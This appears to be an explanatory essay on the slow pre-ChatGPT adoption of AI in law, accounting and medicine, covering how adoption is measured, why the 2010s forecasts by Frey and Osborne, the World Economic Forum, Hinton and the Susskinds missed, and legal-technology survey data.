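# What the slow uptake of AI in law, accounting and medicine before ChatGPT teaches about forecasting its spread

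## What tools did these professions have before ChatGPT, and how is their spread measured?

Between 2015 and 2022 many forecasters expected artificial intelligence (AI) to spread quickly through law, accounting and medicine. Much of the work in these professions is reading documents, checking figures and looking at images. Software can do at least some of that, and companies were already selling products for all three professions, but few lawyers, accountants or doctors adopted them. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers questions on almost any subject, and within three years the share of professionals who reported using AI had risen several-fold.

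The case is useful to forecasters because AI use grew slowly and then jumped suddenly in the same occupations. It is also easy to misread, because the tools sold before 2022 had little in common with ChatGPT and researchers often counted different things when measuring how many people used those products.

### One job per tool

Before ChatGPT, these professions had single-task AI, which is machine-learning software that a developer trained for one job. Machine-learning software finds patterns in examples, whereas older software followed rules that a programmer wrote.

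The best-known example in law is software that helps lawyers find evidence for lawsuits, known as technology-assisted review or predictive coding. In a US civil case, each side can oblige the other to hand over evidence, a stage called discovery. *Finding Better Active Learners for Faster Literature Reviews* (2016) describes a common case in which a company's lawyers may have to find thousands of relevant documents among millions. Traditionally, they read every one. *An Uncommon Task* (Delgado, Barocas and Levy, 2022) describes the software that took over part of this reading. A lawyer marks a sample of documents as relevant or not. The software identifies which words, phrases and file details go with the relevant ones and ranks the remaining documents by likely relevance. Lawyers then read from the top, and the software uses their new decisions to improve the ranking.

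Deciding when to stop reading is hard. *Stopping Methods for Technology Assisted Reviews based on Point Processes* (2023) points out that even an excellent ranking saves no work if lawyers must still read every document. They also can't judge the unread documents by the ones they have read, because a good ranking puts most of the relevant documents first. The tool needed electronic documents and a lawyer's decisions about the particular lawsuit, and it produced an ordered list. US litigants first used it in a civil case in 2012.

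Auditors have a similar problem with a company's general ledger, the record of every transaction. Auditing standards require them to test the entries, and they have long done so with rules drawn from experience, such as flagging entries made at a weekend. According to *Anomaly Detection in General Ledger Data* (Gronewald, Rombach and colleagues, 2026), such rules catch only known patterns and produce very long lists with many false alarms.

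The machine-learning version starts from the whole ledger, which for one client and one year can contain hundreds of thousands of entries. It doesn't need labelled examples of misstatements, which auditors rarely have. The software learns what ordinary entries look like at that company, scores every entry by how far it departs from them, and gives the auditor a ranked list to review as time allows.

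Unusual entries are not always the ones that matter, though. In *Machine learning for journal entry testing*, Gronewald, Scherer and Mehdiyev (2026) planted five kinds of odd entry in a real ledger of about 280,000 postings. Three of their detectors each put, on average, 98 planted entries in the first 100 places, but at least 95.8 of the 98 were of one kind, postings to an account that nobody had used before. An auditor with time to check only 100 entries would have seen almost none of the other four kinds. Although this experiment is recent, researchers were training similar detectors on company ledgers by 2017.

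In medicine the typical tool analyzed scans. Bleeding inside the skull can kill within a day, yet a routine head scan may wait hours for a radiologist, the doctor who interprets it. Arbabshirani, Fornwalt and colleagues built software to detect these bleeds at Geisinger, a health system in Pennsylvania (*Advanced machine learning in action*, 2018). They trained it on 37,084 past head scans, using the radiologist's written report on each as the correct answer. For each new scan it gave a yes or no, without showing where the bleed was. A yes moved the scan from the routine queue to the urgent queue. Over about three months the software checked 347 routine scans and moved 94 of them up, and radiologists found a bleed in 60 of the 94. The median wait was 19 minutes for the scans it moved and 512 minutes for the rest.

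Hospitals could also buy such a tool. Ginat (2021), in *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist*, studied one that the Israeli company Aidoc had developed using about 50,000 scans from nine sites. At Ginat's hospital it caught 88% of bleeds, and 86% of its alarms were right. Outpatient scans that it flagged waited an average of 70 minutes, compared with 674 minutes for other outpatient scans. The gain for emergency scans was too small to distinguish from chance, probably because radiologists were already reading those quickly.

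Each of these tools did one useful task. A radiologist who also wanted to check for rib fractures or lung nodules needed a separate model for each. Deena Mousa, in Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, estimates that covering even a modest share of a day's work would mean switching between dozens of models.

### What a large language model does differently

A large language model (LLM) is the kind of software behind ChatGPT. Its developers train it on a very large body of text, and users can then ask it in ordinary words to attempt many language tasks, such as summarising a witness statement, drafting a letter to the tax office or tidying up a doctor's note. The law firm or hospital doesn't have to collect thousands of labelled examples first.

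The first generation of AI in UK law firms included Kira and Luminance, which lawyers used mainly to analyse contracts. Two years after ChatGPT's release, Joanna Goodman reported in the *Law Gazette* that firms were building internal chatbots on OpenAI's models and trying out general assistants such as Microsoft's Copilot. At Weightmans, the marketing director had Copilot write first drafts of articles for lawyers to mark up and was testing it on bids for new work, neither of which a contract analysis tool could have helped with.

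Broader tools are harder to evaluate. Ginat could put a figure on the bleed detector's accuracy because it answered one question, and the answer was right or wrong. No single figure can do the same for "help with legal work", and Weightmans found that it now needed people to check whether a draft was good enough to show to a lawyer. The two kinds of tool do overlap, since a lawyer can ask an LLM to sort documents for relevance, which was the old tool's job.

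### Diffusion, adoption and depth of use

Diffusion is the spread of a technology through a population of possible users over time. Adoption is the share of people or organisations in that population that use it at all. Depth of use is how much of an adopter's work involves the technology.

Adoption typically follows an S-curve, starting slowly, speeding up and then levelling off. Suppose a new ledger tool is offered to 100 accounting firms. After two years 2 firms use it, after four years 6, and after six years 18. Adoption then speeds up, reaching 40 firms after eight years and 62 after ten. Growth then slows, and the total reaches 74 and later 78, but it never passes 80 because the other 20 firms do no audits and have no use for the tool. Marketing researchers call this ceiling the market potential.

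*Innovation and Diffusion* (Hall, 2004) describes the spread of electric motors in US manufacturing, where they supplied about 4% of mechanical power in 1898. Their share climbed steadily until about 1940 and levelled off near 90%, presumably because other motors suited some specialised uses better. The pace varies widely between technologies. Washing machines took more than 40 years to go from a quarter of US households to three quarters, while video recorders took less than ten.

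Forecasting from the early part of the curve is difficult. The imaginary accounting firms have 6 users in 100 after four years, and at that point adoption could be near the start of a tall S-curve or close to a ceiling of 7 in 100.

It is also hard to decide what to count. Comin and Mestieri (2014) point out in *Technology Diffusion* that the traditional method treats a company as an adopter whether one worker uses the technology or all of them do. Marsh & Cole, an invented law firm, has ten lawyers who each work 40 hours a week. Its town has nine other firms of the same size, for a total of 100 lawyers and 4,000 working hours a week. Depending on what is counted, three quite different situations in this town could each produce a headline with "40%" in it.

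| Headline | What is going on in the town | Firms using AI | Lawyers using AI | Working hours with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "40% of firms use AI" | At Marsh & Cole and three other firms, one lawyer uses a tool for two hours a week | 40% | 4% | 0.2% |
| "40% of lawyers use AI" | At every firm, four lawyers use it for two hours a week | 100% | 40% | 2% |
| "AI is used in 40% of the work" | Every lawyer uses it for 16 hours a week | 100% | 100% | 40% |

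The last column is adoption among lawyers multiplied by depth of use. In the first row, 4% of lawyers spend 5% of their time with the tool, which gives 0.2%. Comin and Mestieri break down credit card payments per head in the same way, into the share of people with a card times the payments each cardholder makes. They also report that the standard S-curve formula fits badly in 53% of cases once the measure includes depth, so a curve for adopters is a poor guide to the curve for work done.

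Real surveys differ just as widely. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that in late 2025 about 18% of US firms used AI, about 41% of workers used generative AI (the kind that produces text or images) in their jobs, and about 78% of the workforce was at a firm that used AI. All three figures can be right, because more than half of US firms have fewer than five employees, while the largest firms employ most of the workers and are the most likely to use AI. Daily use was lower still, at 12% of workers.

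*How Organizations Use AI* (2026), a study of companies that use ChatGPT, reports the percentage of active users who work in each kind of job. It does not report what share of a company's lawyers are users, because the researchers had no count of all the staff in each role.

### Four kinds of evidence

Most evidence on AI adoption comes from surveys, and their results depend on how the questions are worded. Until late 2025 the US Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI in "producing goods or services". When it changed this to "any of its business functions", measured adoption rose from about 10% to 17%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). The increase came from the new wording, which let firms count AI used in marketing and administration.

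Measured adoption also depends on who answers the survey. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) compares European surveys of workers with surveys of firms. In some places firms report AI that workers do not, probably because it runs in back-office systems that the workers never see. Elsewhere workers report more AI than firms do, which fits employees using chatbots on their own initiative. This second gap can be very wide. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work* (2026) reports that in EU education, 86% of workers in one survey used AI, while 22% said that their organisation had adopted it. Respondents may also misreport their use, and Allen suspects that the direction of the error has changed. Soon after ChatGPT appeared, staff may have hidden their use because employers worried about security. More recently, executives may have felt pressure to claim use. If so, surveys exaggerate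 the growth between the two dates.

Insurance claims avoid the problem of self-report, but only medicine has them. US doctors claim payment for each service with a billing code, and some codes are specific to AI. *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (Wu, Wu, Theodorou and colleagues, 2024) tracked such codes through 11 billion claims. *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations* (Liao and colleagues, 2026) did the same for nearly 16 million privately insured adults. Liao and colleagues warn that their count may leave out AI that comes inside a machine or that a hospital installs on its own systems. This omission is serious because no code on their list covers the detection of brain bleeds, so a hospital could run such a detector on every head scan without that use appearing in their figures.

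The third source is employees' online résumés, which researchers can search for terms such as "machine learning" to count the people who build AI at a firm. This works tolerably for a large accounting firm that develops its own tools, but it misses a small practice that buys the same software off the shelf. The number of engineers is also a poor measure of how many auditors use the software. The method is even less reliable for chatbots, which a firm can use without hiring anyone.

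Job advertisements have much the same weakness. Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, searched millions of them and found that under 3% of hospitals advertised any job requiring AI skills between 2015 and 2018. Advertisements show what employers say they want, but not whom they hired or what their existing staff can do, a limit that *Occupational Convergence or Divergence* (2026) acknowledges in its own data. Employers also leave out skills they take for granted, as *How Generative AI Adoption Alters the Demand for Cognitive and Social Skills* (2025) notes. They probably do this more as a technology becomes ordinary, so advertisements may understate adoption most when it is highest.

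Comparing adoption figures from before and after 2022 is risky. Law firms and hospitals usually bought single-task AI as organisations, so surveying organisations was a fair way to measure its use. Many people took up chatbots on their own, which surveys of individuals capture better. If an organisational figure from 2019 is compared with an individual figure from 2025, some of the apparent jump comes from the switch between counting organisations and counting people.

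Some of the rise in use after 2022 is real and needs explaining. The questions are why so few professionals used AI before then, why so many started afterwards, and whether a forecaster could have predicted either from what people knew at the time. The usual explanations are how little of the job the early tools covered, how professionals earn their fees, who is responsible for mistakes, and how much data and setup the tools required. Any explanation has to fit both periods. For example, if fear of lawsuits kept doctors from using a bleed detector in 2019, there must be a reason it did not keep them from using a chatbot in 2025, when patients could still sue.

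## What did forecasters in the 2010s expect?

Forecasts about AI in the professions tended to treat three claims as one: that a machine can do a task, that professionals will use it, and that jobs will disappear as a result. Each can be true while the next is false. Geisinger's bleed detector picked out urgent head scans, but other hospitals didn't have to install one, and Geisinger still needed radiologists to read the scans.

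Four well-known forecasts, made between 2013 and 2016, together cover law, accounting and medicine. Their claims differed, and readers often overstated them.

### Frey and Osborne's 94% for accountants

*The Future of Employment*, a 2013 working paper by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University, estimated that 47% of US employment was at high risk of computerisation. This became one of the decade's most quoted figures, and a journal published the paper in 2017. Frey and Osborne thought machines could take over these jobs in "perhaps a decade or two", which meant between about 2023 and 2033.

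They began by working with a group of machine-learning researchers to pick the 70 occupations they felt surest about. They read the description of each in O\*NET, a US Labor Department database of what occupations involve, and asked whether state-of-the-art equipment could do the job's tasks if enough data were available. They gave an occupation a 1 if they thought a machine could do all of its tasks, and a 0 otherwise.

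The other 632 of the 702 occupations had no label. To cover them, Frey and Osborne took nine O\*NET scores for things that were hard for machines, such as finger dexterity, originality, negotiation and caring for others. They gave the scores and labels of the 70 occupations to a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples. The classifier calculated a number *f* for every occupation. This number was high if the occupation's scores resembled those of jobs labelled 1 and low if they resembled those of jobs labelled 0. The formula *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*f*)) then turned *f* into a probability, so an *f* of 0 becomes 50% and an *f* of 2.75 becomes 94%.

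The classifier rescored the original 70 occupations too, and the result sometimes contradicted the label. Frey and Osborne had given waiters a 0, for instance, but waiters came out at 94%. For the professions in question, the labels and the probabilities agreed:

| Occupation | Label from the researchers | Probability of computerisation |
|---|---|---|
| Accountants and auditors | 1 | 94% |
| Paralegals and legal assistants | 1 | 94% |
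| Lawyers | 0 | 3.5% |
| Physicians and surgeons | 0 | 0.42% |

All four were in the hand-labelled sample, so these numbers depend heavily on what a group of machine-learning researchers believed in 2013. Frey and Osborne tested the classifier by training it on half of the labelled occupations and having it predict the labels of the other half, and they repeated this with 100 random splits. Given one occupation labelled 1 and one labelled 0, it ranked them in the right order about 89% of the time. That is a good result, but it only shows that the labels follow a consistent pattern. If the researchers were wrong about what accountants do, the classifier would have learned the mistake.

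Frey and Osborne wrote that they "make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated," and they listed wages, regulation and political resistance among the omitted factors that could slow automation. However, they also wrote that readers could treat the probabilities as a rough timeline, with machines likely to replace people in the high-probability occupations relatively soon. This helps explain why many people took the paper as a forecast of job losses.

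A July 2022 article from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics read Frey and Osborne's working paper as a forecast that the number of jobs would fall by 47% over 20 years, and compared such predictions with employment data. Between 2008 and 2018 the number of paralegals grew by 13.7% and the number of lawyers by 8.5%, against 6.6% for all occupations. The number of tax preparers, whose work Frey and Osborne had given a 99% probability of automation, fell by 9.7%. Paralegal jobs grew more slowly than the 26.3% the Bureau had expected, but older office software or a weak economy could explain the shortfall as easily as AI. The data end five years after the working paper came out and don't include accountants.

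As a forecast of jobs, the 94% for paralegals looks too early if it was for 2023, and it can't be judged yet if it was for 2033. As a claim about what machines *could* do, it is almost impossible to check, because a job can be automatable for years without anyone automating it.

The low figure for lawyers, 3.5%, rested on the idea that computers would struggle with work that needs originality and social skills. Frey and Osborne revisited this idea in 2023 in *Generative AI and the Future of Work*. They noted that GPT-4 had scored in about the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, and concluded that many social tasks done remotely were now open to automation. They still expected face-to-face relationships and high-stakes work to stay with people. The 3.5% hasn't been refuted, because no machine does the whole of a lawyer's job, but part of the reasoning behind it has. A law firm that had used the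 2013 ranking to judge how useful AI would be to its lawyers would have been badly misled.

### The World Economic Forum's 30% of audits

Unlike Frey and Osborne, the World Economic Forum asked directly about use. In March 2015 it surveyed executives and experts from the information and communications technology sector about 21 "tipping points" and received 816 responses. One tipping point was "30% of corporate audits performed by AI". According to the Forum's report *Deep Shift* (2015), 75.4% of respondents expected this by 2025, and the average expected year was also 2025.

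The average leaves out the 5.1% of respondents who answered "never". The Forum considered but rejected giving them an arbitrary figure, such as 50 years, which would have moved the average only slightly, to about 2027. The bigger weakness is that the respondents worked in technology, not auditing. They knew what software could do, but had no special knowledge of how audit firms buy it or what an auditor needs before signing an opinion.

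The survey also wasn't independent of the previous forecast. In discussing the audit question, the Forum cited Frey and Osborne's 47%, describing it as the share of jobs "highly likely to become computerized" within 10 to 20 years. Frey and Osborne had estimated what machines might be able to do, and two years later the Forum used their figure to support a forecast of what firms would do.

Whether the audit forecast was right depends on what "performed by AI" means. If it means that AI carries out the audit instead of people, the forecast was much too early, since human auditors still run audits and sign the opinions. If it's enough for software to have scanned the client's ledger for odd entries, 30% might be about right or even too low, but there appears to be no published count of such audits to check it against.

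Other answers in the same survey are easier to check. 78.2% of respondents expected driverless cars to make up 10% of cars on US roads by 2025, and 81.7% expected a company to be selling an implantable mobile phone by then. Neither happened. This is a reason to suspect that the respondents overestimated how quickly people take up new technology in general, though it doesn't prove that they were wrong about audits.

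### Hinton and the radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, made the most famous of the four forecasts at a machine-learning conference in Toronto in 2016. He said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning (machine learning with large neural networks) would do better than them within five years. According to the transcript in *Is the Singularity Near?*, he reasoned that the software would get far more experience than any person could, and he added, "It might be ten years". People often leave out that qualification when they quote him. The forecast was therefore due in 2021, or in 2026 at the latest.

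The economist Joshua Gans was in the audience and found Hinton's argument compelling at the time. In 2025, he argued that Hinton's prediction should be judged separately from his advice. The prediction that AI would take over the task of diagnosis from images was a technical one within Hinton's expertise, but the advice to stop training radiologists depended on many things outside it. Gans thinks scientists too often move from technical predictions to such advice.

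The technical prediction has come partly true. Robert Wachter, in *Premature Autopsy* (2026), describes a Swedish trial in which about 80,000 women had either standard breast screening, with two radiologists checking each scan, or screening in which AI looked first and only one radiologist checked the scans it didn't find suspicious. Screening with AI detected 20% more cancers and cut the radiologists' workload by 44%. But breast screening looks for one disease, and most radiology products still do one job each, as the bleed detectors did. Wachter describes a fracture detector that found a break in one forearm bone and missed another an inch away, because the company hadn't trained it on the second bone. Five years was too short for AI to take over the whole task of reading a scan, and ten looks too short as well.

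Even if Hinton had been right about this, the advice would have depended on further assumptions. Reading scans would have to be most of what a radiologist does, but Gans, drawing on the Works in Progress article mentioned earlier, puts diagnosis at about a third of their time. Hospitals would have to adopt the software quickly. The number of scans would also have to stay roughly constant, so that faster reading reduced the need for radiologists. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* that caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, partly because AI had made imaging cheaper and faster.

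Gans and his co-authors had made a similar point in *Prediction Machines*, their 2018 book on the economics of AI. They listed five roles that people would keep in medical imaging, at least for some years:

- choosing which image to take
- using live images during procedures
- interpreting what the machine reports
- training machines on new technologies
- overruling the machine, perhaps because of something it doesn't know about the patient

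They didn't claim that radiologists would necessarily fill these roles, since other specialists might. So they had a good argument against Hinton's advice, but they didn't forecast the number of radiologists.

Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the US has about 10% more active radiologists than a decade ago, that they are in short supply, and that their pay averaged $571,000 in 2025. Some students do seem to have listened to Hinton. In 2020, US medical graduates filled only 41% of the country's radiology training places. Wachter attributes this to a belief that the career had become too risky. By 2024, nearly twice as many were choosing the field.

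In May 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He now expects AI and a radiologist together to interpret most medical images. He put his error at about a factor of three, according to a later summary of one of his talks, Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* That would turn five years into 15, moving the date to around 2031.

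Correctly predicting the direction of change can help a researcher decide what to work on, but it doesn't help a student much, because whether to train radiologists depends almost entirely on timing. Radiology training takes five or six years after medical school. Someone who began in 2016 would have qualified in 2021 or 2022, just when Hinton expected AI to outperform radiologists, and would have found plenty of well-paid work.

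Gans draws a more hopeful conclusion. Some people had called radiologists the canary in the coal mine for AI and jobs. A live canary means the air is safe, though a dead one might have died of something other than gas. Since radiologists looked like the workers most at risk and are doing well, he argues, people should be more confident that AI won't displace other workers.

Radiologists can serve as an early warning for other workers only if they have been exposed to the same threat. The tools that radiologists had covered a small part of their work, and few hospitals used them. Radiologists kept their jobs, which is good evidence that narrow tools with low adoption don't cause mass unemployment, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if a tool could do most of a job and most employers used it.

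### The Susskinds' long run

Richard Susskind, a writer on legal technology, and his son Daniel, an economist, made the broadest forecast. In *The Future of the Professions* (2015), they argued that increasingly capable machines would, in the long run, replace much of the traditional work of lawyers, doctors, accountants and other professionals. They cited many systems that already did professional work.

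Dana Remus and Frank Levy expected a much smaller effect on lawyers. In Legal Futures' *Robot takeover of lawyers' work "unlikely to be as far-reaching"*, they said such successes do "not prove the imminent and widespread displacement of lawyers". This seems right, because a list of successes leaves out the firms that looked at the same software and didn't buy it, and doesn't show how much of a lawyer's week the software covers.

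But it is a little unfair to say the Susskinds thought change was imminent, since they were writing about the long run and gave no year. That makes their forecast too vague to score, because it fits both the slow adoption until 2022 and the jump afterwards.

### What nobody modelled

Sorting the four forecasts by claim shows how little any of them contained about adoption.

| Forecast | Can a machine do the task? | Will professionals use it? | Will jobs go? | Score |
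|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne, 2013 | Yes for 47% of US employment, by about 2023 to 2033 | Left out on purpose | Disclaimed, but widely inferred | Too vague as a claim about ability; too early if read as job losses by 2023 |
| World Economic Forum, 2015 | Assumed | 30% of corporate audits by 2025 | Not asked in the audit question | Too early if AI must do the whole audit; otherwise unscorable |
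| Susskind and Susskind, 2015 | Yes, increasingly | Yes, eventually | Yes, in the long run | Too vague |
| Hinton, 2016 | Better than radiologists by 2021, or 2026 | Assumed | Implied by the advice to stop training | Too early on the task; wrong on training |

None of the four had a model of adoption, meaning an account of who would take up the technology, at what cost and benefit to them, and how fast. The Forum came closest because it asked about use, but it averaged people's guesses at a date without asking what the guesses were based on. The consultancy McKinsey was an exception among the big forecasters, publishing early and late adoption scenarios in 2017.

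## How far did AI spread among lawyers before ChatGPT?

The best record of AI adoption in law comes from the American Bar Association (ABA), the largest organisation of US lawyers, which runs an annual technology survey of lawyers in private practice. About one in ten reported using AI-based tools in 2018, and the share barely changed over the next few years.

| Survey year | All respondents | Large firms |
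|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 10% | About a third (500 or more lawyers) |
| 2019 | 8% | 26% (100 or more) |
| 2020 | 7% | 17% ("big firms") |
| 2021 | 7%, possibly the 2020 figure again | 28% (500 or more) |
| 2022 | Roughly 10% to 15% (estimate) | 23% (100 or more) |

The first row comes from Law Week Colorado's *Will the AI Hype Train Slow Down in 2019?* (2019), the second from the legal news site Above the Law, and the third from Lawyers Mutual's *AI is AWOL in ABA Legal Tech Survey*.

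The figures in the last two rows are less certain. The 7% for 2021 may repeat the 2020 figure, because it comes from an ABA compilation and, according to Above the Law's *ABA Report Lawyers and Technology Trends in 2021* (2021), most of the surveys in it dated from 2020 and 2021. For 2022, LawSites' *ABA Tech Survey Finds Growing Adoption of AI in Legal Practice* (2025) gives 23% at firms of 100 or more lawyers, 11% at firms of 10 to 49, and none among solo lawyers. The total therefore depends on firms of two to nine lawyers. The ABA reported that just over 15% of small firms were using AI or interested in it that year, so their use was between zero and about 15%. Weighting each group by its share of respondents in the ABA's 2022 survey of litigation technology gives a total of roughly 10% to 15%.

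These year-to-year changes are small. In 2023, when the total was still 11%, only 440 lawyers answered the question about AI use. If earlier samples were about that size, chance alone could shift the total by two or three points either way, so the fall from 10% to 7% may not be real. The large-firm figures are even noisier, since only 89 of the 440 lawyers worked at firms of 100 or more lawyers.

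The gap between large and small firms is much clearer. In 2019, 26% of lawyers at firms of 100 or more reported AI tools, compared with 5% at firms of two to nine, 4% of those practising alone and 0% at firms of 10 to 49. The trade news site Artificial Lawyer's *ILTA Survey* (2019) offers a plausible reason. The tools were good at getting through tens of thousands of pages, which is work that big companies and banks send to big firms. A lawyer who drafts wills alone has little use for them. The share of all lawyers who would ever have adopted this generation of software may have been quite small.

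### Technology managers and English solicitors

In 2019 the International Legal Technology Association (ILTA) asked 537 firms about their plans for AI and machine learning. Its members run law firms' technology, so they should know what software a firm has bought even if its lawyers don't. Artificial Lawyer reported that 10% of the firms had at least one tool in production, 7% were piloting one, 25% were researching the options and 54% weren't pursuing AI at all. Above the Law put the share using or testing AI at 20%, slightly more than the 17% in Artificial Lawyer's figures. It suggested that ILTA's figures were higher than the ABA's because more of ILTA's respondents worked at large firms.

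In ILTA's 2018 survey, all the firms with more than 700 lawyers said they were pursuing AI projects, and more than a third had a tool in production (*Artificial Intelligence & Machine Learning Survey*, 2019).

Artificial Lawyer was pleased with the 2019 figures and expected "steady and gradual" growth, but growth was slower than that. Litera's *ILTA Technology Survey 2022 Tracks What Firms are Buying* (2022) reports that, on the same question three years later, 11% of firms had a tool in production and the share not pursuing AI had risen to 60%. An earlier survey by the consultancy Altman Weil, covered in LawSites' *Survey* (2017), found that 7.5% of firms with 50 or more lawyers were using AI in 2017 and another 29% were starting to explore it. If most of the firms exploring AI had gone on to buy it, adoption by 2022 would have been several times higher.

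Large firms were open to the technology. Thomson Reuters' *Large Law Firm Technology Survey* (2020) interviewed 112 people with a say in technology decisions at 66 firms. Of the thirty or so who rated automated contract review, 46% thought it would be very or extremely valuable to their firm. But when all 112 were asked what mainly drove their firm's investment in technology, 72% said improving lawyers' performance and only 7% said automating legal services.

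Oxford University researchers ran a survey with the Law Society, the professional body for solicitors in England and Wales, from November 2019 to January 2020. Fewer than a quarter of respondents had used any AI-assisted legal software. The Law Gazette reported that 16% used AI for due diligence (checking a company's contracts and records before a deal) and 12% for reviewing documents in litigation.

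Those two percentages are probably shares of a smaller group. Legal Futures' *Don't believe the hype* gives the 16% as a share of the solicitors who had used AI, and adds that just over a quarter of the same group used it for legal research. That can't be a quarter of all respondents, because fewer than a quarter of them used AI for anything. If Legal Futures is right, only about 4% of the solicitors surveyed used AI for due diligence. The researchers sent questionnaires to 10,000 solicitors, received 353 completed ones and did not claim that these were representative. People who answer a survey about legal technology are probably keener on it than most, so true use may have been lower still.

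### Technology-assisted review, ten years after the courts allowed it

Technology-assisted review, software that ranks documents for a lawsuit, should have been the easiest AI for lawyers to adopt. It did a tedious and expensive job, researchers had compared it with human reviewers, and a judge had approved its use ten years before ChatGPT.

Suppose a company has 100,000 emails that might bear on a lawsuit, and 10,000 of them are relevant, though nobody knows that yet. The lawyers use software to find them. They train the older version once at the start, while the newer version, called continuous active learning, keeps learning as they read. They stop after reading 20,000 emails, of which 8,000 were relevant, so their precision, the share of what they read that was relevant, is 40%.

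The other side in the case cares more about recall, the share of all the relevant emails that the lawyers found. To estimate it, the lawyers draw a random sample of 1,000 from the 80,000 emails they haven't read. If 25 of the 1,000 (2.5%) are relevant, then the unread emails probably include about 2,000 relevant ones. The lawyers have therefore found about 8,000 of 10,000 relevant emails, a recall of 80%, by reading a fifth of all the emails.

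Two experiments persuaded many people that technology-assisted review was at least as good as reading every document. In 2010, Herbert Roitblat and colleagues had two teams of people and two computer systems re-sort a sample of documents that lawyers had already sorted for a real case. The systems agreed with the original decisions at least as often as the new human teams did, but this is limited evidence of accuracy, since the original lawyers may have been wrong. In 2011, Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack used results from a public contest for search software, in which senior lawyers had settled disputes over which documents were relevant. On average, the technology-assisted reviews found 77% of the relevant documents with a precision of 85%. People reading every document found 59%, with a precision of 32%.

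Keeling, Chhatwal and colleagues (2020), in *Humans Against the Machines*, argue that enthusiasts exaggerated what both studies showed. They point out that Grossman and Cormack measured the software's precision only after people had checked its choices, so the 85% reflects the work of software and lawyers together. In their own tests on real cases, Keeling and colleagues found that predictive coding missed a substantial portion of the documents that lawyers went on to use as trial exhibits. The four worked for a law firm, a telephone company's legal department and a consultancy that advises on legal data analytics. They wrote that they used predictive coding in almost all their own matters, so their objection is to leaving the whole review to software. There is good evidence that lawyers with the software find relevant documents at least as well as lawyers without it, while reading much less.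 The evidence that the software finds the few documents that decide a case is much weaker.

Courts approved technology-assisted review early. Judge Andrew Peck allowed it in 2012 in the New York case *Da Silva Moore*, the first ruling to do so according to Austin's *3 Reasons People Avoid Using TAR in their Cases*. In *Rio Tinto v. Vale* (2015), Peck treated it as settled that courts would let a party use the method if it wanted to. In *Hyles v. New York City* (2016), he declined to force the method on a party that preferred keyword searches. The English High Court also approved it in 2016, in *Pyrrho v. MWB*.

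A decade after *Da Silva Moore*, a widely quoted figure for the use of predictive coding was 25.9%, from a survey by the trade blog eDiscovery Today. This was the share of respondents who said they used predictive coding in all or most of their cases, not the share of all lawyers who used it or of all cases in which it was used. According to *2022 State of the Industry Report is Now Available* (2022), 281 people answered the survey in November and December 2021. Another 36.3% used predictive coding in very few or none of their cases, which leaves about 38% in between. Only 28.1% of respondents worked at law firms, while 40.2% worked for companies that sell software or services for this kind of work.

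So the 25.9% is the share of specialists who had made the tool their normal method. Doug Austin, who runs the survey, thinks even this share is probably higher than in the legal profession as a whole. The year before, 31.1% of 183 respondents gave the same answer. Austin attributes the drop to a broader sample, but with so few respondents it could also be chance.

Other surveys of predictive coding gave very different results. ComplexDiscovery's *Casting a Wider Net?* (2020) found that 80% of respondents used it in at least 5% of their work, a much lower threshold. In the ABA's 2022 litigation survey, 19.2% used predictive coding to review electronic documents, while 80.6% used keyword searches. Respondents had been lawyers for 27 years on average, and nearly half described themselves as mainly litigators, but 73% were completely unfamiliar with predictive coding. Adoption was high among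 specialists and low across the profession, and even specialists used the technology for only a modest share of their work.

Austin gives several reasons why lawyers were slow to adopt predictive coding. Many don't understand how the software decides and don't want to defend it in court. Some prefer to add more reviewers, perhaps partly because they bill by the hour. He cites a case in which the defendants planned to have 15 people review 225,000 documents for between $140,000 and $235,000, with no sign that anyone had considered the software. He adds that opponents rarely ask a lawyer to prove that a keyword search worked, but often demand proof for predictive coding. Peck, by then retired, similarly complained that opponents wanted so much involvement and checking that they put people off using it. A firm could therefore face more disputes if it chose predictive coding, the better method,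 than if it kept using keyword searches.

### Kira and ROSS

The start-ups that sold AI to lawyers in these years had mixed success. Kira made software that finds and extracts particular clauses in contracts, such as those that let a supplier walk away if the company changes hands. When the law firm Addleshaw Goddard licensed it, only a couple of such tools were on the market, all from start-ups with little outside money, the firm's head of innovation told Goodman. Investors came later, then acquirers, and Kira now belongs to the legal software company Litera. Kira succeeded, but in a small market. In a 2022 survey of 68 firms in Lex Mundi, an international network of law firms, 27% were using tools for contract analysis or document review and 25% planned to (Lex Mundi's *What legal tech categories are member firms using now*).

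MyCase's *Survey* (2020) describes a study in which 20 experienced lawyers and an AI program looked for risks in five confidentiality agreements. The program was 94% accurate and took 26 seconds, while the lawyers averaged 85% and 92 minutes. Poor accuracy on the test documents therefore doesn't explain why more firms hadn't bought AI. But confidentiality agreements are short and fairly standard, so lawyers with long, unusual contracts had reason to wonder how far the result applied to them. In the ABA's 2019 survey, 51% named accuracy as a major concern about AI.

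Students founded ROSS Intelligence, a legal research company, in 2014. A lawyer typed in a question and ROSS returned relevant passages from court opinions, as TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) explains. To train the system, ROSS used material derived from headnotes, the short summaries of the legal points in each case on Westlaw, the dominant research database. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, sued for copyright infringement in 2020. ROSS closed its service in early 2021, blaming the cost of the lawsuit, and was bankrupt by the time it lost in the district court in February 2025, as Sag (2025) notes in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*. An appeals court upheld that ruling on 29 September 2026. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the appeals court was mistaken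 about what copyright covers.

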